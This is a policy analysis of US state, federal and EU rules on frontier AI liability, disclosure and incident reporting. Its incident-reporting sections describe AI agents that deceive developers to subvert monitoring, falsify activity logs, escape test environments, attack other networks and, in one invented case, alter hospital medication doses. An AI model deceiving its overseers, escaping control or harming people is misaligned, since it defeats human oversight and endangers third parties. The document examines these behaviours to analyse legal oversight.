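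Many insurers have been moving away from covering AI risk. Older business policies often neither mention nor exclude AI, which leaves insurers exposed to claims they never priced. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. One Berkley exclusion would apply to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG told the newspaper that it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

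Insurers worry less about one large claim than about thousands at once. Ten thousand businesses may run agents on the same model, so a single bad update could injure customers of all of them in the same week. Insurers can normally offset one policyholder's bad year with another's good one, but not when all of them have the same accident. Some specialist insurers do sell AI cover, typically after testing the policyholder's system and with limits in the tens of millions of dollars. If a small deployer's policy excludes AI and its agent injures someone, the victim can collect only from the firm's own assets, and even a moderate accident can exceed those.

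### The nuclear model

American nuclear operators faced the same difficulty in the 1950s. Insurers offered only $60 million of cover per plant, far less than a serious accident could cost, and companies were reluctant to build reactors without protection. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of federal indemnity and capped total liability for an accident at $560 million. In 1975 Congress began replacing the federal money with payments from the industry.

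The operator of a large nuclear reactor now buys $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country pays into a common pool, up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, in instalments of about $25 million a year. With roughly 95 reactors, the two layers come to about $16 billion, and liability is capped at that total. If the damage is greater, the Price-Anderson Act commits Congress to take whatever action it finds necessary to compensate the public, but sets no money aside. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld the cap, partly because of that commitment.

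In return for the cap, victims do not have to work out which firm can pay, because the scheme covers suppliers and contractors as well as the operator. After a serious release of radiation, the operator also gives up defences such as having taken reasonable care.

An AI version could raise much more than the insurance market offers. If five developers had to contribute up to $4 billion each, victims could draw on up to $20 billion even if the developer responsible was bankrupt. Each developer would also have a reason to watch the others, because it would pay for their accidents. But the developer responsible would bear only a fifth of the pool's payments, and a cap would remove its reason to worry about harm above the cap. It would also be hard to decide who should be a member, because an open-weight or stolen model can run anywhere, unlike a reactor, which has a licence and a fixed site.

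Weil rejects the comparison with nuclear power. He thinks a cap makes sense only if liability exists to compensate victims, whereas he wants it to deter catastrophes. He also argues that nuclear operators can have limited liability because regulators know how to make plants safe and can impose strict rules, but nobody can yet write equivalent rules for frontier AI. He adds that capped liability and strict regulation together almost entirely stifled nuclear power. The regulation seems the likelier cause, since a cap makes a plant cheaper to run.

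His objection to the cap is sound, but the pool does not need a cap. A legislature could require developers to fund shared cover and leave each one liable for any harm the cover doesn't pay for. This would still fall short of full deterrence, but it would leave victims better off than relying on one company's assets.

### Protection in exchange for good conduct

Several recent bills would have limited developers' liability in return for disclosure or testing, without requiring them to set aside money for victims. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from many civil claims over errors in work that professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers do with AI. To qualify, a developer would have to publish the instructions that govern the model's behaviour and a description of the model, and keep both up to date. It would remain liable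 for recklessness, fraud and deliberate misconduct.

Lummis argued that professionals need to know a tool's limits before they can take responsibility for how they use it, and that developers need predictable rules. But under the bill, a patient injured by a careless developer's model might have a claim only against the doctor, even if the doctor had read everything the developer published and had no way to detect the error. The bill does not cover agents that injure strangers. It does not appear to have left committee and, like the AI LEAD Act, will lapse if this Congress ends without passing it.

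Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which state senator Bill Cunningham filed in February 2026, went much further. As Munis (2026) explains in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, it would have protected frontier developers from liability for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage. This included harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons made with a model's help. To qualify, a developer only had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report and not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a developer could also qualify by agreeing to the European Union's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The protection would have ended if the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

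SB 3444 would have left a careless but not reckless developer liable for killing 99 people but not for killing 100. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would instead impose strict liability once 100 people have died. For the developer worth $20 billion, SB 3444 would have cut the expected loss from $200 million to almost nothing, unless a court was likely to find recklessness.

OpenAI supported the bill in April, saying that this approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Giving up $20 billion would matter to victims even if, as a supporter could argue, no company can pay for a real catastrophe anyway. The public would also have gained limited transparency in return, because California already required large developers to publish safety frameworks. Anat Lior, a law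 professor at Drexel University, told Munis that intent and recklessness are a very low standard for highly dangerous activities, where liability typically does not depend on fault. American courts have not yet classed AI as such an activity, so in practice the bill would have replaced negligence with recklessness as the standard for liability.

OpenAI changed its position in May, when its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor" and that the company had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes this account from the newsletter Transformer. On 22 May the Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee, and it had gone no further by mid-June. In July the governor signed a different bill, endorsed by both OpenAI and Anthropic, that requires outside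 safety audits (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*).

As introduced in February 2025, California's SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI systems. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2025) describes a legal presumption that could protect the developer of a certified model in a civil action. That protection would give developers a reason to accept outside testing, and a specialist certifier could update its standards faster than a legislature. But certifiers paid by developers may compete to be lenient, and a victim would then have to overcome a presumption based on a weak test.

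That presumption does not appear in accounts of the version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes SB 813 as setting criteria for designating independent verification organisations, while a companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to get an audit. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that, under one of the two laws, an audit can help reduce liability for AI harms, which is well short of immunity. A developer could show a jury a good audit as evidence of reasonable care. If the audit found a problem, a victim could use it to show that the developer knew.

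OpenAI supported both California laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared that a separate Californian auditing system would fragment regulation further while national and international standards were still developing.

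## What must be disclosed before anything goes wrong

A developer can keep a voluntary audit private until a lawsuit forces its disclosure, usually after the harm has happened. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the largest models to disclose some of what they know about the dangers in advance. The California and EU laws already apply. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, though the main duties in Illinois begin a year later.

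### California's framework and reports

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. This total includes computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

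A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework covers how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. It also covers the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

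A risk counts as catastrophic here only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded human control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A framework can therefore comply without covering the suicides alleged in the suits against OpenAI.

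SB 53 lets each developer decide how much risk is too much and which tests to run, but requires it to follow its own framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. What used to be a voluntary promise is now enforceable, which also gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague. A developer that skips a test breaks the law if it promised to test every model for the ability to escape its environment, but would be unlikely to if it had promised only "appropriate" testing.

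When a developer releases a new or substantially changed model, it must publish a transparency report. Smaller frontier developers need only list the release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. The system cards that companies already publish with their models can serve as the report.

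A developer owes no transparency report on a model until it makes the model available to others. Large developers must, however, send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the confidential portal for submitting them. This is the standing duty closest to the incidents of 2026, because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal evaluation.

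The duty to send a summary of "any assessment" is also the hardest to check. A developer that assesses little has little to send. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, and only officials with a specific need to know may read them. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years, but they do not have to give it to the state. The attorney general could demand documents in an investigation, but would first need a reason to open one.

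*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), Carnegie's report on SB 53, uses its title to describe the law's approach, in which companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and government checks their claims. The report considers SB 53 a critical first step but calls for California to strengthen its system for evaluating models. It also examines how detailed frameworks should be. People who understand this field move between the companies and their overseers. One of the report's writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

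### Registration in New York and audits in Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* largely copies the definitions, framework and transparency report in California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how amendments brought it closer to SB 53, partly by basing the "large" category on revenue instead of computing power. In California, developers must describe how they "approach" each subject in the framework, while in New York they must still describe "in detail" how they "handle" it, which gives a regulator a better argument against a vague document. New York developers also need the state's agreement to submit summaries on internal use less often than quarterly. The state may pass those summaries to other government bodies, a power that SB 53 does not expressly give California's office.

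New York also requires registration. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state opened a portal on 10 November 2026 where large developers must register by 1 January 2027. The registration section of the Act, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement gives the company's names, addresses and contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the past five years. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a model changes owner, and they share the cost of running the scheme.

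Registration is not a licence, since the section does not let the state refuse a developer on the ground that its model is dangerous. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. For other violations, large developers can be penalised up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

DIGIT, a new office within the Department of Financial Services, will run the scheme. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will independently evaluate advanced systems and help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks. The attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

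Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to pay for outside audits under the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. According to National Law Review, registration begins in January 2027, and from January 2028 large developers must have a published framework and a yearly audit by an independent third party. The auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflict of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy and send both to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

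The auditor reports on the developer's internal controls and on whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, which requires developers to follow their own frameworks. A good audit should therefore reveal if the developer skipped a test it had promised, but need not reveal if the promised tests were too weak.

### Notification in the European Union

The EU's 2024 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of the American one and applies regardless of the developer's revenue. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. It may argue that its model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its abilities or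 number of users.

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks it finds and secure the model against theft. It must also keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and publish a summary of its training data. A code of practice from July 2025 offers one way to comply. Developers that sign it give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model justifying its release. Companies that decline to sign, as Meta did, must show by other means that they meet the Act's requirements.

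The European public sees less of this than the Commission does, because developers who follow the code need to publish summaries of their safety documents only where that would help to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Act applies to models that developers place on the European market, so it covers a model used only for a company's own research less clearly than the state laws do.

| Law | Trigger | Content | Recipient | Secrecy | Maximum penalty |
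|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Over 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries | Public; summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services | Redactions allowed; summaries confidential | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same, with a connection to New York | Same, plus registration with ownership details | Public and DIGIT | Redactions allowed; summaries confidential | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not registering |
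| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027, with framework and audits from 2028 | Frontier model; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Framework, transparency reports, registration, yearly audit | Public, emergency management agency and attorney general | Published audit may be redacted | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not registering |
| EU AI Act, duties since August 2025 | Over 10^25 operations, or designation | Notification, technical documentation, safety documents, training-data summary | Commission; limited publication | Officials must protect trade secrets | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

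The Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, a fine of 3% would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The penalties in SB 53 and RAISE apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that published no transparency report would break either law without owing the civil penalty.

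### What a compute threshold catches and misses

A developer can estimate before training whether its model will cross a threshold. The usual rule is that training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Parameters are the model's weights, and active parameters are the ones it uses for a given token, which can be far fewer than the total. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

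Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters on 2 × 10^13 tokens. Training takes about 4.8 × 10^25 operations, so the European rules apply but the American state laws do not. With 5 × 10^13 tokens, it takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations and the model crosses both thresholds. The smaller model would also cross the American threshold if the developer later used another 6 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, bringing the total to 1.08 × 10^26.

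This predictability is the main advantage of a compute threshold, which is otherwise a rather poor measure of a model's danger. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same abilities with fewer operations. A rival could distil the larger model into one with 4 × 10^10 active parameters, trained on 2 × 10^13 tokens. That would take about 4.8 × 10^24 operations, below both thresholds, yet the small model might keep some of the most dangerous abilities. The training count also excludes the computing power a model uses when it runs, although a model can do more if it works on a problem for longer or has better tools.

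Modified models are another gap, because SB 53 and RAISE count a firm as a frontier developer only if it uses, or intends to use, the required computing power itself. A firm that removes the refusals from an open-weight frontier model with little computing power therefore owes no framework or transparency report, even though it may have made the model much more dangerous. Similarly, a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product to sell does not count as large, because that threshold is based on revenue.

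California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department can only recommend changes, whereas the European Commission can amend its own threshold.

### The FRONTIER Act and stricter state laws

Congress is considering a national version of these duties. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. It would keep the threshold of 10^26 operations but define a large developer as one that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. That would cover some laboratories that spend heavily and sell little, but it would still exclude any with no revenue. The Commerce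 Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if smaller models became dangerous.

Large developers would register, publish a framework and undergo a yearly compliance audit, much as in Illinois. They would also have to send the department an unredacted copy of anything they published with redactions. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have their safeguards examined by a licensed independent verification organisation, which would report at least every six months on whether those safeguards were adequate.

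"Adequate" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the size and probability of both. The Illinois audit leaves out this comparison, but the comparison requires the same kind of estimate that makes Weil's punitive damages formula so hard to apply. The bill does give verifiers a reason not to be lenient, because the department could revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately safeguarded.

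The dispute is mostly about section 9, which would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at statutes such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, even though the word "new" might seem to spare existing laws. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate deployers, so ordinary negligence suits should survive. The ban on state incident-reporting rules would cover developers of any AI model, but the federal reporting duty would cover only frontier developers, so a company below the frontier threshold might not have to report incidents under either state or federal rules.

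The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents the bill as giving developers a single, clear national standard. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argues that differing state rules are especially costly for small businesses. His argument is reasonable for state AI laws in general but weak for frontier laws, which apply to a handful of rich companies and mostly require the same documents. The association's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035 is also weak evidence against frontier laws, because it concerns state AI laws in general. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate also depends on the association's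 own assumptions about AI adoption and productivity.

An earlier draft from the same two sponsors, the Great American AI Act, would have frozen state AI laws for three years, and opponents had already attacked it. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the floor set by state laws "into a federal ceiling" (Roll Call, 2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but said it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so much state law. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers also opposed the freeze (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). One of them was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own bill on frontier AI had died in the state Senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed" to it.

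The July bill overrides state law on fewer subjects than that draft, but its override has no end date. If states gave up only the duties in their current laws, the trade might be a good one. The bill's penalties run to $1 million per violation per day, so a 100-day breach could cost $100 million, and no state requires an outside judgment of whether safeguards are adequate. But when a new risk appeared, states would have to wait for Congress to act.

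On 19 November, Trahan proposed a revised outline that would make the federal rules a minimum, so more protective state laws would survive. She had not released the full text by 29 November. A federal minimum would address Carson's objection but give the industry much less of the uniformity it wants, since any state could still add requirements.

H.R. 9925 had not become law by early December 2026. In September it was before two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that month that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. Like the AI LEAD Act, H.R. 9925 will lapse in January if it has not passed. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Frank Pallone,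 a Democrat, is in line to chair the main House committee responsible for the bill (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). Trahan's floor now looks a likelier starting point than the July text. Her party would still need Republican votes to reach the 60 usually required in the Senate, and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

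The White House has meanwhile relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but no regulator can fine a company for breaking it. A company that publicly and falsely claimed to follow the accord might still be sued for misleading safety claims. Eight state attorneys general filed suits of that kind against OpenAI two weeks after the signing.

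## When an incident must be reported, to whom and how fast

California, New York and Illinois also require every frontier developer, including those with too little revenue to count as large, to report any "critical safety incident" to the state. All three states define the term in the same words. The European Union requires reports of a "serious incident", which is a broader term.

### Critical safety incidents

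The definition in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archive copy of the law, covers four kinds of event, three of which require actual harm.

Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, must be reported only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign intelligence service could copy a company's best model, and the company would not have to report the theft to the state until the copy had killed or injured someone. By then, the company might be unable to tell that the harm came from its model.

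Loss of control of a frontier model also counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. One minor injury is enough. The law does not define "loss of control". If an agent leaves its test environment, runs on a stranger's servers for a week and deletes data there, this rule applies only if somebody is hurt as a result.

The definition also includes harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", but it is unclear how much harm must occur. On a narrow reading, an incident must have killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. On a broad reading, a cyberattack that could have killed hundreds but injured one person would count, because the injury came from a catastrophic risk. Property includes intangible property, so destroyed data can count towards the $1 billion. A fall in the value of a company's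 shares cannot, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection points out in its analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025).

Deception is the only kind of reportable event that requires no harm. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deceiving a user or a stranger is not enough. An agent that escapes through a misconfigured network without hiding anything from its developer would not meet this test.

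The law excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Without this exception, developers who test whether a model will deceive them might have to report the results of ordinary safety research. But the exception is fairly narrow. Suppose a developer is testing a model's hacking skills, and the model falsifies its activity log to hide that it has reached the internet. The test was designed to elicit hacking, so the exception should not cover the false log. The developer could still argue that a false log does not demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the law provides no way to measure the increase in risk.

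Earlier versions of the bill were broader. According to the Assembly committee, one change made to address opponents' concerns limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Developers therefore don't have to report every intrusion, but the state may learn of a theft only after it has led to an injury that a warning could have helped prevent.

The definitions in *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* (Public.Law) and the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) match California's. The states differ mainly in their deadlines and in who receives the reports.

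### Serious incidents in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

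In Europe, one death is enough to make an incident reportable, even if nobody lost control of the model. A suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot could therefore be reportable there, but it would probably fall outside the American definition.

Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay". It sets no deadline in days, but the 2025 code of practice does. Developers that sign the code agree to send a first report within two days if their model seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, within five for a serious cybersecurity breach, within ten for a death, and within fifteen for other serious harm. The five-day deadline covers cyberattacks and the theft of weights, even if nobody is injured. Signatories also agree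 to send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Meta did not sign the code, so it has to judge for itself what counts as undue delay.

Article 73 imposes a separate duty on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They must report incidents to a national market surveillance authority within 15 days, or within ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The main EU rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so Article 73 has little practical effect yet.

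### The deadlines

| Rule | The clock starts when the developer | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | discovers the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours | DIGIT, the new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
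| EU code of practice | becomes aware that its model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The start date for incident reporting in Illinois is not entirely clear. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reporting among the duties that begin in January 2028. The Act sets that date for the framework and the audit but not for incident reporting, and the Act as a whole takes effect on 1 January 2027. A cautious developer would assume that it must report incidents from the earlier date.

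All three states have a faster deadline for emergencies. If a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering the danger. In New York, this emergency report does not replace the ordinary one, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so the developer must still report to DIGIT within 72 hours.

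The emergency rule applies only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident, which makes it weaker than it sounds. If a developer learns that thieves are using its stolen weights to prepare a biological attack, the theft doesn't meet the definition until someone is hurt, so the 24-hour duty doesn't yet apply despite the urgent danger. Before anyone is injured, the duty can arise only if the model has deceived its developer or a catastrophic risk has already led to property damage.

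### When a developer has discovered an incident

SB 53 does not specify whether a developer "discovers" an incident when it learns what happened or when it concludes that the incident meets the definition. On the second reading, a developer could let its lawyers deliberate for weeks before the 15-day reporting period began.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) leaves less room for delay, because the 72 hours can run either from the developer's formal determination or from when it learns facts that support a reasonable belief. A developer seems unlikely to succeed in arguing that the word "or" lets it count from the later determination, since it could then postpone its report by postponing its own decision. Illinois avoids this problem by using only the reasonable-belief test. The law also generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work,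 so the clock may start when an engineer learns the facts, even if the board has not.

None of these deadlines requires a developer to look for incidents. If the evidence is in logs that nobody has read, the developer has neither discovered the incident nor learned the facts, so careless monitoring can delay the report indefinitely.

The table shows how the deadlines, in calendar days, combine in an invented case. A large frontier developer does business in all three states and has signed the EU code. It runs an agent on a model that it also sells in Europe. The agent falsifies its logs, breaks into the network of a hospital group with sites in Illinois and Ireland, copies patient records and changes some medication doses.

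| Date in 2027 | What happens | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The agent breaks in and changes the doses | Nothing yet |
| 2 March, 9 a.m. | The hospital group finds that an intruder has copied patient records in Ireland | The group's own 72-hour clock under EU data protection law starts |
| 4 March | A patient in Ireland dies of a wrong dose | Nothing from the developer, which does not know |
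| 5 March, 9 a.m. | | The hospital group's report to the Irish data protection authority |
| 9 March, 9 a.m. | An engineer at the developer recognises the agent in the group's published account of the attack and the death | The developer's clocks start |
| 10 March, 9 a.m. | | Emergency notice under all three state laws, if the changed doses still endanger patients |
| 11 March | | First report under the EU code, if the disruption of the hospitals was serious and irreversible |
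| 12 March, 9 a.m. | | Reports to New York and Illinois |
| 14 March | | First report under the EU code for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| 15 March | A committee at the developer concludes that this was a critical safety incident | California's clock starts, if discovery means reaching this conclusion |
| 19 March | | First report under the EU code for a death |
| 24 March | | Report to California, if discovery was on 9 March |
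| 30 March | | Report to California, if discovery was on 15 March |

In practice the developer would send the AI Office one report by the earliest European deadline that applied. The New York and Illinois reports are due three days before the committee meets, so the developer would miss both deadlines if it waited for the committee.

The death makes this an easy case. If the agent had only copied the records, the EU code's five-day deadline would still apply. In the American states, the duty to report would depend on whether falsifying the logs demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

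### Who can read the reports

Incident reports are exempt from public records requests in all three states. In California, the Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. Illinois has almost the same rule. In New York, DIGIT has more freedom. It may send reports to other government bodies at its discretion, and it "may consider" those risks but does not have to. Wiley notes that DIGIT can also make regulations requiring further information after an incident.

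The public gets only yearly reports of anonymised, combined information, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. With a handful of developers and perhaps one or two incidents a year, it may be hard to make such a report both anonymous and useful.

The incident-reporting rules do not require the developer to tell the victim. In the invented case, the developer could send every report on time without telling the hospital group that the developer's agent had attacked it, unless patients were still in danger and the group was the right authority to warn. The rules also do not require the developer to warn other companies whose agents might behave the same way, and the EU has a similar gap. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that European rules do not require an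 outside investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn.

Victims and other members of the public can also send reports. The state agencies must review reports from developers, but may choose whether to review those from the public.

A plaintiff suing a developer could ask for an incident report the developer filed under SB 53. The report is exempt from public records requests, but that exemption does not stop a court from ordering the developer to produce its own copy, and SB 53's reporting section has no rule against using a report as evidence.

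### Older duties to report a breach

A break-in by an AI agent can also trigger laws that aren't specific to AI. The engrossed text of Illinois SB 315 makes its duties "cumulative" with those under other law, so reporting to the state would not excuse a developer from sending a breach notice required by another law.

Most of these older duties fall on the organisation whose data or systems the intruder reached. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the organisation responsible for personal data must tell the data protection authority about a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. California requires businesses to notify residents whose personal information was exposed, normally within 30 days. A firm that stores the data for someone else must tell the owner.

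American securities law works in a similar way. Under a 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule, a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The rule covers threats to the company's own systems and information. If an agent breaks into a listed bank, the bank may have to disclose the attack, but the agent's owner would not have to under this rule unless its own systems were also at risk. A listed owner might still need to tell investors about a large lawsuit.

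The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 would require companies to report incidents to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours. The duty applies only once CISA's final rule is in force, and the agency missed its October 2025 deadline for issuing it. This duty would also fall on the attacked organisation, such as a power company or hospital.

Breach laws put the duty to report on the victim. This makes sense when the intruder is a criminal who will never report anything, and the victim also knows whose records were on the server and how to reach those people. But a company whose agent has broken into someone else's system can be identified and contacted, and its logs may show how the agent got in and what it copied. Breach laws require the company to do little with that information unless the incident exposed data it was responsible for.

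### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has proposed a federal duty that would start much earlier than the state duties. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists his bill as H.R. 9477, introduced on 25 June 2026 and referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give the Commerce Department 180 days to decide which models and developers could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The department could use thresholds based on abilities instead of computing power. A developer would have to report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that a reportable event had occurred, and sooner if there was an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm.

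The bill would require developers to report incidents even if no one was hurt. It covers behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access, as well as the theft of weights and attempted theft that had a credible prospect of success. Developers would also have to report some dangerous abilities, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons or to speed up AI research without prompting.

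The exception for tests is narrower than California's. It applies only if the behaviour came solely from an evaluation designed to elicit it, the model is not in production, and the behaviour does not indicate similar behaviour in real use. A developer that found its model trying to disable monitoring in a test would have to report it if the model would probably do the same when customers use it.

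A near miss must be reported if serious harm was reasonably likely and something other than the developer's safeguards prevented it, such as luck or a third party. If an agent obtained the password to a power station's controls and failed only because an engineer there had changed it that morning, the agent's developer would have to report the attempt. If the developer's monitoring had stopped the agent, the near-miss rule would not apply, though the rule on unauthorised access probably would.

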